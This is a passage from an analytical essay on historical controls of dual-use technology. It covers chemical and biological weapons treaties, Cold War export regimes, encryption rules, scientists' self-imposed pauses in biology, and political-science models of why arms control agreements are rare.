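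The inspectors had correctly doubted Syria's declaration for a decade and had regularly told the other members so. The BWC had nobody to do this when the Soviet Union was cheating. But the CWC's inspectors could not find Syria's hidden weapons until the government fell. In Libya, Muammar Gaddafi also kept back shells filled with mustard agent after the country joined the CWC in 2004. The new authorities declared them after rebels overthrew him in 2011.

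### Novichok and the schedules

In March 2018 somebody poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter Yulia in the English city of Salisbury. Both survived, but Dawn Sturgess, a local woman, died that July after her partner found a discarded perfume bottle containing the poison. Britain identified the poison as a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that Soviet chemists had developed in secret, and OPCW laboratories confirmed the British analysis. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence, but Russia denied involvement.

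The general purpose criterion already made the poisoning illegal, but Novichoks were not on the schedules. The Russian chemist Vil Mirzayanov had revealed the programme in the early 1990s, and governments had left its products off the list, apparently in part because they feared that listing them would help others make them. In November 2019 the CWC's members agreed to add several groups of chemicals to Schedule 1, combining a proposal by the United States, Canada and the Netherlands with one by Russia. The additions took effect in June 2020 and were the first since governments signed the treaty in 1993.

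Two months after the revised schedules took effect, Navalny was poisoned and fell ill on a flight in Siberia, but survived. The OPCW found a nerve agent that resembled the newly listed chemicals but was not on the schedules, which had taken 27 months to revise after the Salisbury attack.

Governments can condemn and punish the use of an unlisted poison under the general definition, so gaps in the schedule matter less than they seem to. A longer schedule mainly helps inspectors and customs officers, because it requires more chemicals to be declared and limits trade in them. But a government that makes a few grams of poison for an assassination will not declare them, and inspectors who visit chemical factories are unlikely to find so little.

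### Aum Shinrikyo

Both conventions bind governments, so a small group can break the ban even if every government complies. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect, had thousands of followers, plenty of money and members with scientific training. It tried to spread anthrax and botulinum toxin in the early 1990s but is not known to have harmed anybody with them. Its anthrax was a harmless vaccine strain. The sect then turned to sarin, killing eight people in Matsumoto in 1994 and more than a dozen on the Tokyo subway in March 1995. Thousands more needed treatment.

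Japan had belonged to the BWC since 1982. It had signed the CWC, but that treaty did not take effect until 1997. Police had found chemical traces of sarin near the sect's compound four months before the subway attack, but Japan had no specific law against making sarin. It passed one in April 1995 and ratified the CWC that September.

The CWC now requires every member to make such conduct a crime, which gives police a reason to act before anyone releases a poison. The OPCW's *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons* also lists chemical security among members' responsibilities. Requiring sellers to report purchases of listed chemicals could have made it harder for Aum to buy ingredients through its front companies. But OPCW inspectors visit sites that governments declare, which would not include a secret laboratory, so stopping a group like Aum depends mostly on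 police and alert suppliers.

Destroying government arsenals also leaves less for such groups to steal. Syria's new government gives this as one reason to find Assad's remaining chemical weapons. But destroying weapons does not remove the knowledge of how to make them, and the jihadist group Islamic State made its own mustard agent in Iraq and Syria.

Aum was rich and determined and still failed to make a biological weapon that worked, but this offers limited reassurance because it was only one group, using the methods of the early 1990s. Biological tools have improved a great deal since then. Companies that screen DNA orders now provide a check on individuals that neither treaty does.

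### How much inspection explains

States violated both conventions. The Soviet Union broke the BWC on an enormous scale, and Syria and Libya hid weapons from the OPCW's inspectors. Inspection clearly strengthened the chemical ban by checking the destruction of declared weapons and giving early warning that Syria's declaration was false. It is much harder to know how many governments inspection deterred.

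Biological weapons are also easier to hide. Armies that planned to use chemical weapons kept thousands of tonnes of them, while a biological programme can keep small samples in a freezer and grow more when it needs them. After the Gulf War of 1991, the same UN inspectorate searched Iraq for both kinds of weapon, with powers to go almost anywhere. Iraq immediately admitted having chemical weapons, though it did not declare all of them, and by 1994 inspectors had supervised the destruction of most of what they knew about. Until July 1995, Iraq denied having made biological weapons.

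The inspectors obtained that admission by checking trade records. Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of the nutrients used to grow microbes, mostly in 1988, while its hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year. Iraq then admitted making biological agents, but did not admit loading them into weapons until August, after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law fled to Jordan. This suggests that inspectors can find evidence of a biological programme, but that doing so is slower and harder than finding chemical weapons, even in a defeated country.

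Differences in military value also complicate the comparison. Soldiers with masks and suits can survive many chemical attacks, and by the 1980s the superpowers had less reason to keep their old gas shells. Biological weapons act slowly and may spread to the attacker's own side. The United States renounced them in 1969, before the BWC existed, and destroyed its stockpile without international inspectors. American and British officials accepted a treaty without inspection partly because they thought cheating would bring little military advantage, though Soviet planners evidently disagreed.

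The politics also differed. Governments negotiated the BWC during the Cold War, when the Soviet Union rejected intrusive inspections. It accepted the principle of challenge inspections for chemical weapons in 1987, as relations with the West improved, and the CWC was ready for signature in 1993. Accepting inspectors may therefore have been a sign that governments were already prepared to give up the weapons. If the BWC had included the same inspection system in 1972, the Soviet Union might still have cheated, although it would have had to hide tens of thousands of workers from inspectors as well as spies.

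## Secrecy, export rules and restraint by scientists

Some controls on dual-use technology do not rely on a treaty or inspectors. A government can classify research, refuse export licences or withdraw funding, and scientists can agree not to do an experiment. These controls are quicker to set up than a treaty because fewer people have to consent, but they bind fewer people.

### Cryptography

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. It protects bank transfers and medical records, and hides the plans of spies and criminals. Until the 1970s most American encryption experts worked for the government, mainly at the National Security Agency (NSA), which also breaks foreign codes. American law put encryption on the same export list as tanks and missiles, so anyone who wanted to sell it abroad needed an arms licence.

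The government lost its near-monopoly on knowledge of cryptography when academics took up the subject. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published a way for two strangers to agree on a secret key over a line that anyone could tap. A year later, three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found a practical system, now called RSA. It relies on the fact that computers can easily multiply two large prime numbers, but nobody knows a fast way to recover the primes from the product. Roughly speaking, a user publishes the product, which lets anyone encrypt a message, and keeps secret the primes, which decrypt it.

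In 1977 an NSA employee warned the engineers' professional society that publishing cryptography research might break the arms-export rules. The researchers published anyway, and the following year Justice Department lawyers advised that requiring academics to get a licence for their papers would be unconstitutional. Mathematicians at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, had found the equivalent of RSA in 1973 and kept it secret until 1997. The MIT group rediscovered it about four years after GCHQ found it, which is close to von Neumann's estimate that secrecy could last half a decade.

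The export rules outlasted the secrecy because they applied to products. By the early 1990s American companies could easily get permission to export encryption software only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and each extra bit doubles the number. In 1995 a French student, Damien Doligez, found one such key in eight days, using about 120 workstations. Three years later the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a campaign group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in 56 hours. At that speed a 128-bit key would take about 30 billion billion years, so a small change in the permitted key length could determine whether messages were readable.

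Free software weakened the rules further. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a strong encryption program, and copies soon appeared abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for three years but never charged him. The rules did not cover printed books, so his supporters published the program's code in books. In 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned about 6,000 pages of a later version back into a computer.

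In 1993 the Clinton administration had offered a compromise, the Clipper chip. It would strongly encrypt telephone calls, but two government agencies would each hold half of a spare key, which police could obtain with legal authority. The chip sent a block of data that identified the spare key, and the receiving chip checked the block with a 16-bit code. Matt Blaze of AT&T Bell Laboratories showed in 1994 that a user could try random blocks until one passed, as about one in 65,536 would. The call would still be encrypted, but police could not use the block to identify the spare key. Few people outside the government bought a Clipper phone in any case.

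Commercial encryption came off the munitions list in 1996. In January 2000 the government let companies export consumer products with keys of any length to most countries after a single review. In *Sovereign by necessity*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) attribute the failure of the controls to academic publication, open-source software and pressure from industry. The legal basis for the controls was also weakening, because federal judges had begun to treat computer code as a form of speech.

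The export rules helped delay the spread of strong encryption. Most people use whatever security comes with their computer or phone, and for years that was weak or absent, so intelligence agencies could read more than they otherwise would have. Nobody outside the agencies can say how useful this was. Some of the delay would have happened anyway, since few members of the public wanted encryption before they began shopping online in the mid-1990s. The rules did much less to keep careful spies and criminals from using encryption, because they could download PGP.

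Under the rules, American companies lost sales or maintained two versions of a product, with the weaker one going to foreign customers. In 2015, after the rules had ended, researchers found that many websites still supported the old export-grade keys, and that an attacker could trick some browsers into using them. By then, breaking such a key took about seven hours and $100 of rented computing.

### CoCom and the Soviet bloc

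Machines are easier to stop at a border than software. From 1949 to 1994, the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan used the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to coordinate which technologies they would not sell to the Soviet bloc. Lind and Mastanduno (2025) explain in *Hard Then, Harder Now* that CoCom remained an informal "gentlemen's agreement" because some governments wanted to play down their discrimination against the East. Delegates met regularly in Paris to negotiate lists of banned technologies, including computers, telecommunications systems and metalworking machinery. A member that wanted to sell a listed item had to ask the others for an exception, and any of them could refuse. Each government enforced the decisions on its own companies.

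The aim was to deny the Soviet bloc advanced technology, "or at least to delay" its arrival, according to a 1987 panel whose conclusions appear in the National Academies' *Findings and Key Judgments of the Panel*. It is uncertain how much delay CoCom caused. Maurice Mountain, who directed the Defense Department's export controls, thought in 1978 that the controls had contributed to an American lead in electronics of about two to five years. The number of components on a chip was doubling roughly every two years, so with a lag of that size, Soviet chips would have had between a sixth and a half as many components as American ones. Philip Hanson, in the study that Lind and Mastanduno consider authoritative, concluded that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military development.

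The effect of Western export controls is hard to separate from the Soviet economy's own failings. In a 1986 report cited in Merton's *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today*, the CIA judged the Soviet chip industry to be eight or nine years behind. It blamed Soviet production and management more than export controls, which it thought were only "possibly" a factor. Merton also shows how badly Soviet organisations used the technology they could buy. A 1975 survey found that many of the 4,000 photocopiers Xerox had sold to the country some years earlier stood idle, while 85% of design offices still copied drawings by hand on tracing paper. CoCom, the Western committee that coordinated export controls, was also not the only obstacle to trade. *The Economic Consequences of Geopolitical Fragmentation* (2024) estimates that all the barriers across the Iron Curtain were together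 equivalent to a 48% tariff in 1951.

Later writers disagree about how well CoCom's export controls worked. ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* concludes that CoCom worked "for all intents and purposes". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a review of historical studies that found no "substantial evidence" of a significant effect on Soviet technology. The Hoover Institution's intermediate position, which seems the most defensible, is that short lists agreed among many countries can restrict particular technologies, but that attracting and managing talent probably matters more. Merton thinks the best indirect evidence that the controls worked is how hard the Soviet Union lobbied against them, which at least suggests that its leaders found them damaging.

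CoCom also failed to stop some illegal sales. In the early 1980s Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway sold the Soviet Union $17 million of computer-controlled machine tools, which the Soviets used to make quieter submarine propellers. American intelligence analysts discovered the propellers in 1987. One estimate of the damage reached $30 billion, but Merton points out that it rested mainly on a claim that the United States would have to replace all its nuclear submarines. The true cost is unknown. Spying was a larger problem than illegal sales, and the 1987 panel observed that export controls could do nothing about it.

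The lists also tended to grow. A 1976 report to the Defense Department, known as the Bucy Report, shifted attention from finished products to the know-how for making them. It also argued for controlling ordinary commercial computers, because using them would increase the Soviets' "cultural preparedness" for advanced technology. By 1987, factories worldwide were producing some personal computers and memory chips in such numbers that the panel considered them impractical to control. American law required officials to drop a control when foreign buyers could easily get the item elsewhere, but in four years the responsible office had found this in only 3 of 20 cases.

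The panel's study put the cost of the controls at 188,000 American jobs and $9 billion in 1985, and said they were damaging relations with allies. Stephen Bryen, the Pentagon official in charge, replied that the recommended changes would undo "a very effective program", according to the Los Angeles Times' *High-Tech Curbs Backed* (1987). Neither side could settle the matter, and the panel acknowledged in the National Academies' *Evidence on the Technology Transfer Problem* that intelligence arrived too late to be used in assessing the latest tightening of the rules.

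### Why the Wassenaar Arrangement is weaker

When CoCom's members designed its successor in the 1990s, they no longer shared an enemy, and they wanted Russia to join. In April 1993, Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin had agreed to work together to remove obstacles to Russia's high-technology trade, according to NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement*. The new arrangement therefore names no target, and its members can neither formally review nor veto one another's planned sales, as *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again* (2019) explains.

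Any member can veto changes to the lists, because every change needs the agreement of all 42. CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy* reports that adding a technology can take up to three years. The members cannot expel Russia, since the arrangement has no procedure for it and Russia could block any attempt to create one. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says Russia has tended to treat the exchange of information about exports as a chance to gather intelligence.

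Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Russian vetoes have kept several proposed additions off the list. Other members have since adopted the blocked controls outside the arrangement. In 2024 France, Britain, Canada, Italy, Japan and others introduced national controls on items such as quantum computers and advanced semiconductors. That September the United States began letting companies export certain controlled technologies without individual licences to countries with equivalent rules. Eleven countries had adopted or announced such rules by then.

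European Union governments belong to Wassenaar individually, and the European Commission had no general power to add items that the international bodies had not agreed. The governments solved this in May 2025 by formally committing to control the blocked items, which allowed the Commission to add them to EU law. A second group of additions, mostly data-centre chips and equipment for making semiconductors, took effect on 20 November 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026).

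These workarounds deprive Russia of its veto but make the rules less uniform. Over half of the EU's members have extra national controls. WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025) describes how an exporter can avoid them by moving a product to a member state that does not control it and shipping it from there. EU law lets a government require a licence for goods on another member's national list, and in July 2026 the Commission published a compilation of those lists, according to Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026). Closing the loophole still depends on governments choosing to use that power.

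Wassenaar still works in part. SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls* finds that it and the other export-control groups kept making small updates in 2025, and that no member seriously tried to dismantle the groups. Countries outside Wassenaar, including Israel and Singapore, have adopted similar lists. Some recent changes loosen controls that industry has overtaken. For instance, battery cells now need a licence only above 500 watt-hours per kilogram, up from 350. The Australia Group, which covers chemical and biological goods, has instead tightened its controls to cover machines that can automatically make DNA chains longer than 500 bases, down from 1,500.

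Export rules are also hard to enforce. President Volodymyr Zelensky said that the 549 weapons Russia used in one night's attack in October 2025 contained nearly 103,000 foreign-made components, many from countries that restrict exports to Russia. Traders move these parts through China, Turkey, the United Arab Emirates and elsewhere. Many of the parts are cheap and common, so the case shows how hard it is to control commodities but is weaker evidence about controls on scarcer goods, such as the machines that make advanced chips.

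### Gene splicing and the Asilomar rules

Scientists have sometimes stopped work before any government told them to. In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, creating recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents, into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other scientists worried that the bacterium might escape and spread the virus's genes, so Berg postponed the experiment.

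In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria. As far as anyone knows, everybody complied. The following February, about 140 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and agreed to resume most of the work under precautions that grew stricter with the estimated risk. The riskier experiments required sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them, and a few experiments remained off limits.

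The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, turned these ideas into official guidelines in 1976. It relaxed them repeatedly as scientists gained experience and no recombinant organism caused the feared harm. By the early 1980s, most ordinary experiments needed only standard precautions. This is better described as revising a temporary measure than as ending the control, because people had learned that the danger was smaller than they first thought.

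Scientists gave up little by observing the pause. It lasted about seven months and covered a small part of a young field, and they could expect to resume most of their experiments. Most worked at universities on public grants, and Berg later wrote that such an agreement would be harder to reach once many biologists worked for companies. The organisers had left biological weapons off the agenda, and the Soviet Union was setting up a secret programme that would use the new techniques to make them.

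### Pathogen research: pauses and policies

Experiments that make a germ more dangerous have divided scientists. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, reported that they had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu in much the way people do. The teams argued that knowing the mutations would help health officials recognise a dangerous strain. Critics thought that the virus might escape or that someone might copy the method. Leading flu researchers voluntarily paused such work in January 2012, planning to wait 60 days, but the pause lasted a year. Journals published both papers during the pause.

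In October 2014, after several accidents at government laboratories, the White House stopped new federal funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious in mammals. The pause halted about 20 projects, though officials soon exempted some of them. It ended in December 2017, when the health department introduced a special review for research on enhanced pathogens with pandemic potential. The department sent only a few projects through this review in the following years.

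The number is small partly because the definition required officials to predict whether an experiment would make a virus more dangerous, which scientists often do not know until they have done it. In 2016, for instance, the NIH decided that the pause did not cover work on hybrid bat coronaviruses, part of it at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, because the agency did not expect those viruses to become more dangerous to people. Critics have disputed that decision ever since.

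The Biden administration wrote a broader policy, due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May President Donald Trump signed an executive order to replace it. The order ended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in countries such as China and Iran, suspended it elsewhere until a new policy was ready, and gave officials 120 days to write one. Institutions that broke the rules could lose federal research money for up to five years. In July 2025 the NIH identified about 40 projects that might be covered, including work on tuberculosis. Officials missed the September deadline for the new policy, so laboratories faced a suspension without a settled definition of what it covered.

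A funder can enforce a pause without inspecting anybody, because researchers need its next grant. But this does not work on companies or foreign laboratories that the United States does not fund. The executive order also called for a plan to cover privately funded work, which would probably require Congress to pass a law. Nobody has shown that the 2014 pause prevented an accident, but it affected so few projects that there might not have been one even without it.

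### Edited babies

Editing the genes of an embryo changes every cell of the future child, who can pass the changes on. CRISPR, a method of cutting DNA at a chosen place, made this much easier in the 2010s. The organisers of an international summit in December 2015 declared that it would be irresponsible to attempt a pregnancy with an edited embryo until scientists had dealt with the safety problems and society broadly agreed that doing so was appropriate.

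In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos, trying to make them resistant to HIV. A third edited child was born later. Chinese guidelines already prohibited the procedure. A court found that his team had forged an ethics approval and sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. Several American scientists had known or suspected what he planned, but none warned about it publicly. The biologist David Baltimore, who had chaired the 2015 summit and had been one of Berg's co-signers in 1974, called the affair a failure of self-regulation.

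He Jiankui's experiment was a serious breach, but no other scientist had announced a gene-edited baby by the end of 2025. In 2020, Françoise Baylis and colleagues counted 75 countries that prohibited the procedure, five of them with possible exceptions. China made it a specific crime in 2021. Parents who want to avoid passing on a genetic disease rarely need editing, because they can usually have doctors test several embryos and choose a healthy one.

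Demand for embryo editing may grow as the technique improves. In 2025 an American company called Preventive announced that it had raised about $30 million to study whether doctors could edit embryos safely, and several scientific societies called for a ten-year moratorium. A clinic that offered higher intelligence or longer life would attract many more customers than one that prevented rare diseases, so the restraint of the past decade would be weak evidence that the prohibition would hold.

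### Mirror-image bacteria

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other like a pair of hands, and life mainly uses one form of each molecule. Proteins consist of "left-handed" amino acids, while DNA contains "right-handed" sugars. Chemists can make the opposite versions, which are useful in medicine because the body's enzymes break them down slowly. A mirror-image bacterium would consist entirely of these opposite versions.

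In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that nobody should create a mirror bacterium, which would be built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary bacteria. Immune systems recognise many germs by the shape of their molecules and might fail to detect it. The viruses and many of the predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might be unable to attack it. If it could find enough food that both ordinary and mirror bacteria can use, it might cause fatal infections in people, animals and plants and spread without limit. The scientists thought building one was at least ten years away. They asked funders not to support attempts unless new evidence showed that the danger was not extraordinary, but did not oppose research on mirror-image molecules. Some of them had worked towards mirror life, including Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who gave up her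 project.

Most of the scientists who have discussed the warning since accept that nobody should build a mirror bacterium, but they disagree about how far research leading towards one should go. A mirror-image ribosome, the cell's machine for making proteins, could produce useful drugs cheaply, but it would also bring a mirror bacterium closer. Bostrom's point about neglected technologies applies here, because chemists who never intend to make the organism may still make it easier for somebody else to do so. So far, scientists have given up almost nothing by holding back, and nobody has yet been able to build the organism.

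### Firearms in Tokugawa Japan

Japan's control of guns is the longest-lasting supposed example of technological restraint. Noel Perrin, an American professor of English, made it famous in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979). Portuguese traders brought matchlock guns to Japan in 1543, and Japanese smiths soon copied them in huge numbers. Perrin thought Japan had more guns than any European country by the end of the century. The Tokugawa shoguns, who took power in 1603, then restricted gunmaking to a few places, required government permission for each order, and approved fewer and fewer orders.

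Perrin thought Japan was able to turn away from guns because its large warrior class disliked a weapon that let a farmer kill a trained swordsman, and because an island country was hard to invade. He also drew a lesson for the nuclear age, that people can choose to abandon a weapon they know how to make.

Historians of Japan have disputed much of the book. Conrad Totman, reviewing it, argued that peace explains the decline of guns better than hostility to them does. The Tokugawa had won the civil wars, and after putting down a rebellion in 1638 they fought no major war for two centuries. Lords kept guns in their armouries, and gunnery schools continued to teach. David Howell, in *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan* (2009), showed that farmers owned many guns, often under licence, to frighten or shoot the boar and deer that ate their crops.

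Japan kept the gun, but its gunsmiths largely stopped improving it. They were still making matchlocks in the early nineteenth century, long after European armies had replaced theirs. It is hard to say how much the licensing system contributed to this, since gunsmiths with no war to supply would have had few orders anyway.

### Why some controls held

The cases differ in how many people could have broken the control, how much anyone wanted to, and whether officials had something physical to watch.

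| Control | Who could break it | Demand at the time | What officials could control | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption exports | Any good programmer, by the 1990s | Strong and growing | Products, but not free software | Collapsed by 2000 |
| CoCom | Companies in a few industrial countries | Strong | Machines and components | Probably some delay, with serious leaks |
| Recombinant DNA pause | A small number of laboratories | Strong, but scientists could wait | Grants | Held until the planned meeting |
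| Pathogen funding pause | Laboratories with federal grants | Moderate | Grants | Held, but covered only federal money |
| Edited babies | Many laboratories and clinics | Weak | Clinics and medical licences | One known breach |
| Mirror-image bacteria | Nobody yet | Very weak | Grants and rare materials | Not yet tested |
| Tokugawa firearms | Gunsmiths under one government | Weak during the long peace | Workshops and guns | Improvement stalled, but guns remained |

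Weak demand for the restricted technology is the most consistent feature of the restraints that held for years. Where demand was strong, as with encryption and the goods on CoCom's lists, people found ways around the rules. The successes are therefore less encouraging than they look, because a control that few people want to break has not been tested much. The recombinant DNA pause is a partial exception, since biologists badly wanted to do the experiments, but they only had to postpone them for a few months, not abandon the field.

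Having few suppliers helps contain a technology only until others have a reason to start supplying it. The United States runs GPS and deliberately degraded its civilian signal until 2000. It can still deny the service in a crisis, and Woodward and Rogoyski argue that this possibility was enough to make Europe, Russia and China spend tens of billions of dollars on their own satellite navigation systems. According to Merton, strict American export rules on satellites similarly helped European manufacturers, and the American share of the commercial market fell from 73% in 1995 to 25% in 2005. Today's export controls on AI chips carry the same risk, since a country that cannot buy the chips has a strong reason to learn to make them.

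Customs officers can stop physical goods, but those goods do not necessarily stay scarce. CoCom could restrict specialised milling machines much more easily than personal computers, which had once been rare and expensive. Funders can similarly withhold grants without having to find a hidden laboratory. Encryption had no such point of control after 1991, when anyone with a telephone line could copy PGP.

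Fear can replace enforcement when the people able to do the work would also suffer from it. A biologist who released a mirror-image bacterium would be in as much danger as everyone else, as would a researcher in 1974 if a tumour virus had escaped. A company selling encryption faced no comparable danger from its own product. But shared fear is least useful against the rare person who does not feel it, such as He Jiankui, who did not think he was doing anything terrible.

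Occasional failures of restraint by scientists matter more in fields where a single breach can do more harm. He Jiankui's editing of human embryos affected three children, whose long-term health is still uncertain, and governments had time to tighten their laws afterwards. If someone built and released a mirror-image bacterium, the effects might be impossible to reverse. One failure of restraint in a decade could therefore be tolerable for embryo editing but disastrous for mirror life, even if scientists in both fields were equally careful.

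## Comparisons across many technologies and agreements

A single case can show why one control held, but not whether a similar control would hold for another technology, so political scientists have compared many weapons and treaties. Rivals rarely agree to limit their arms. In *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), Vaynman counts about 225 such agreements since 1713, which makes them only somewhat more frequent than wars between states. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), Coe and Vaynman put world military spending in 2016 at about $2.7 trillion, or 2.2% of world output, and ask why rivals do not save some of it by agreeing to cut back.

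### Why an innocent state might refuse inspectors

Coe and Vaynman think arms control agreements are rare partly because inspection open enough to prove compliance may also reveal secrets that weaken the inspected state. They call this the transparency-security trade-off. Inspectors who check a military base for banned weapons, for example, may also learn how to attack it. Coe and Vaynman think the fear of secret cheating cannot be the whole explanation, because without the risk of exposing secrets, a state could prove its honesty by letting inspectors go wherever they liked.

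In their model, one state could build a new weapon, and another could respond with an attack, sanctions or weapons of its own. Both would save money by making a deal in which the first state gives up the weapon in return for concessions. The first state will keep its promise only if cheating carries a high enough risk of losing those concessions, so the other state must be able to detect cheating reliably. Sometimes spies and satellites are enough. Otherwise, the deal needs inspectors, but they must not learn so much that their own government would rather attack than keep the deal.

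A hypothetical example shows how the two requirements interact. Suppose a secret weapon would be worth 100 units to the state that built it. Each month of work costs 1 unit and has a 5% chance of success, and a deal saves the two states 10 units by averting a war. Ignoring the model's discount for future gains, a month of cheating is worth 5 units minus the cost of 1, or 4. The other state can offer at most 10 units for compliance, so a cheating state must face at least a 40% chance of losing them to be deterred. The work would succeed in 5% of months, and the finished weapon would then reveal itself, so monitoring has to catch about 37% of the attempts that have not yet succeeded.

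The same 10 units limit how much the inspectors can safely learn. The first state could expel them and arm openly, which would also be worth 4 units. That leaves 6 units to persuade the other state not to exploit what its inspectors have seen. If inspection improved that state's prospects in a war by more than 6 units, no deal could satisfy both sides. Faster weapons development makes a deal harder to reach because it requires more inspection and also lowers this limit. If better technology doubled the monthly chance of success to 10%, monitoring would have to catch 89% of unfinished attempts, and inspection could improve the other state's prospects by only 1 unit.

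Without the trade-off, the model always allows a deal, however tempting it is to cheat, because perfect inspection would leave each state as strong as before and save both the cost of competing. The model also suggests that refusing inspectors is weak evidence of cheating. Coe and Vaynman prove that, where no deal is possible, a state keeps inspectors out to protect its position in a war. It gains nothing by hiding its weapons programme, because its rival already assumes that it has one.

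The trade-off is worse for some limits than for others. Inspectors can check a ban on producing bomb material at a fairly small number of large plants. A ban on turning that material into weapons would be harder to check, because the work is small-scale, quick, easy to disguise as tests of ordinary explosives, and could be done on any military base. A limit of a hundred warheads needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, since a few hidden warheads would matter less. Secretive governments also have more to lose from inspection than those whose press already reports on the army and the economy.

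### Iraq, the interwar powers and the superpowers

Coe and Vaynman test the model on three periods of rivalry, which together account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed UN inspectors even though, as American investigators later established, it had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996. The United States was trying to have Saddam Hussein overthrown at the time, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Saddam lived in palaces large enough to hide weapons work, and the office that concealed the weapons programmes also handled his personal security. Tapes of his meetings show officials discussing whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

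American leaders took the obstruction as evidence that Iraq had weapons to hide. Their inference does not quite fit the model, which assumes that both sides know how much inspection would harm the inspected state. Coe and Vaynman's further claim that without the trade-off Iraq would have accepted full inspection and there would have been no war in 2003 is doubtful. Inspectors returned in November 2002, visited one of the palaces within days and found no active programme, but the United States still invaded four months later.

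Between the world wars, the great powers limited their battleships but not their armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could keep count. Aircraft factories could switch from civilian to military production, and checking them would have required inspectors. Britain opposed inspection partly because its stocks of war material had run dangerously low. The minister responsible for the navy spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard", and officials feared that if France saw how little Britain had, it would stop believing Britain's promise to defend it. The United States did not want Japan to learn about American defences in the Philippines. Governments could have made checking easier by banning all motor vehicles, including civilian ones, but no industrial country would have agreed to that.

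The Cold War offers a better test, because the same two governments negotiated about the same missiles twice. In talks on medium-range missiles from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its most sensitive factories. In the second round, from 1985 to 1987, American officials proposed access to only one production plant. They also devised a sensor that could detect banned missiles leaving the plant without revealing the design of permitted ones. The result was the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987. But Soviet politics had also changed after Mikhail Gorbachev took power in 1985. His colleagues concluded that the army objected to inspection more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect Soviet strength.

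Coe and Vaynman suggest that better sensors could ease the trade-off, as could an impartial inspectorate that reported only whether a state was complying. Iraq shows the weakness of the second idea, because American intelligence infiltrated the UN inspectorate there. Iran expressed a similar fear when it complained that its attackers had exploited the IAEA in 2025. The 2015 nuclear deal was meant to limit that danger by focusing inspections on civilian nuclear plants. Coe and Vaynman think Iran could not safely have granted easy access to its military bases, because that would have helped the United States choose targets.

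### Four zones

The trade-off depends partly on the technology. Vaynman and Volpe, in *Dual Use Deception* (2023), sort weapons technologies by two properties. "Distinguishability" is how easily an observer can tell military use from civilian use. It depends on how the equipment looks and is developed, where armed forces keep it, and how quickly a civilian version could be converted. "Integration" is how widely armed forces and civilian industry use the technology. An inspector at a drone factory might learn about many weapons besides the banned one, while one at a nuclear power station learns little about a country's tanks or ships. When West German officials worried in 1967 about Soviet spying through IAEA inspections, they mentioned only the loss of nuclear know-how.

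Vaynman and Volpe list 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry weapons. They count five of these twice because they changed so much, which makes 29 episodes. They then look at whether governments reached any agreement to limit each one.

| Zone | Easy to distinguish? | Widely used? | Episodes | Episodes with an agreement | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive | Yes | No | 2 | 2 | Long-range rockets since 1970, early satellites |
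| Detection problem | No | No | 6 | 3 | Nuclear and chemical technology |
| Disclosure problem | Yes | Yes | 16 | 16 | Warships, aircraft, artillery |
| Dead zone | No | Yes | 5 | 1 | Cyber weapons, recent drones, modern biotechnology |

In the "dead zone", checking compliance requires intrusive inspection, which reveals too much. The only agreement there is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no verification system. Where intrusive visits are needed but don't reveal too much, states can accept them, as they did for nuclear and chemical plants. Where such visits would reveal too much but aren't needed, states rely on spies and satellites or restrict where inspectors may go. The Korean armistice, for instance, confined inspection teams to certain ports of entry.

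The results support distinguishability much better than integration. All 18 episodes involving distinguishable weapons produced some kind of agreement, although in three of them victors imposed it on a defeated country. Only four of the other 11 episodes produced one. Those four agreements came in three of the six episodes with narrowly used technology and one of the five with widely used technology. Chance alone would put at least three of the four in the narrowly used group about 35% of the time. The 18 successes are also not fully independent evidence, because a single treaty can cover several weapons. The 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe, for example, limited tanks, artillery, aircraft and helicopters.

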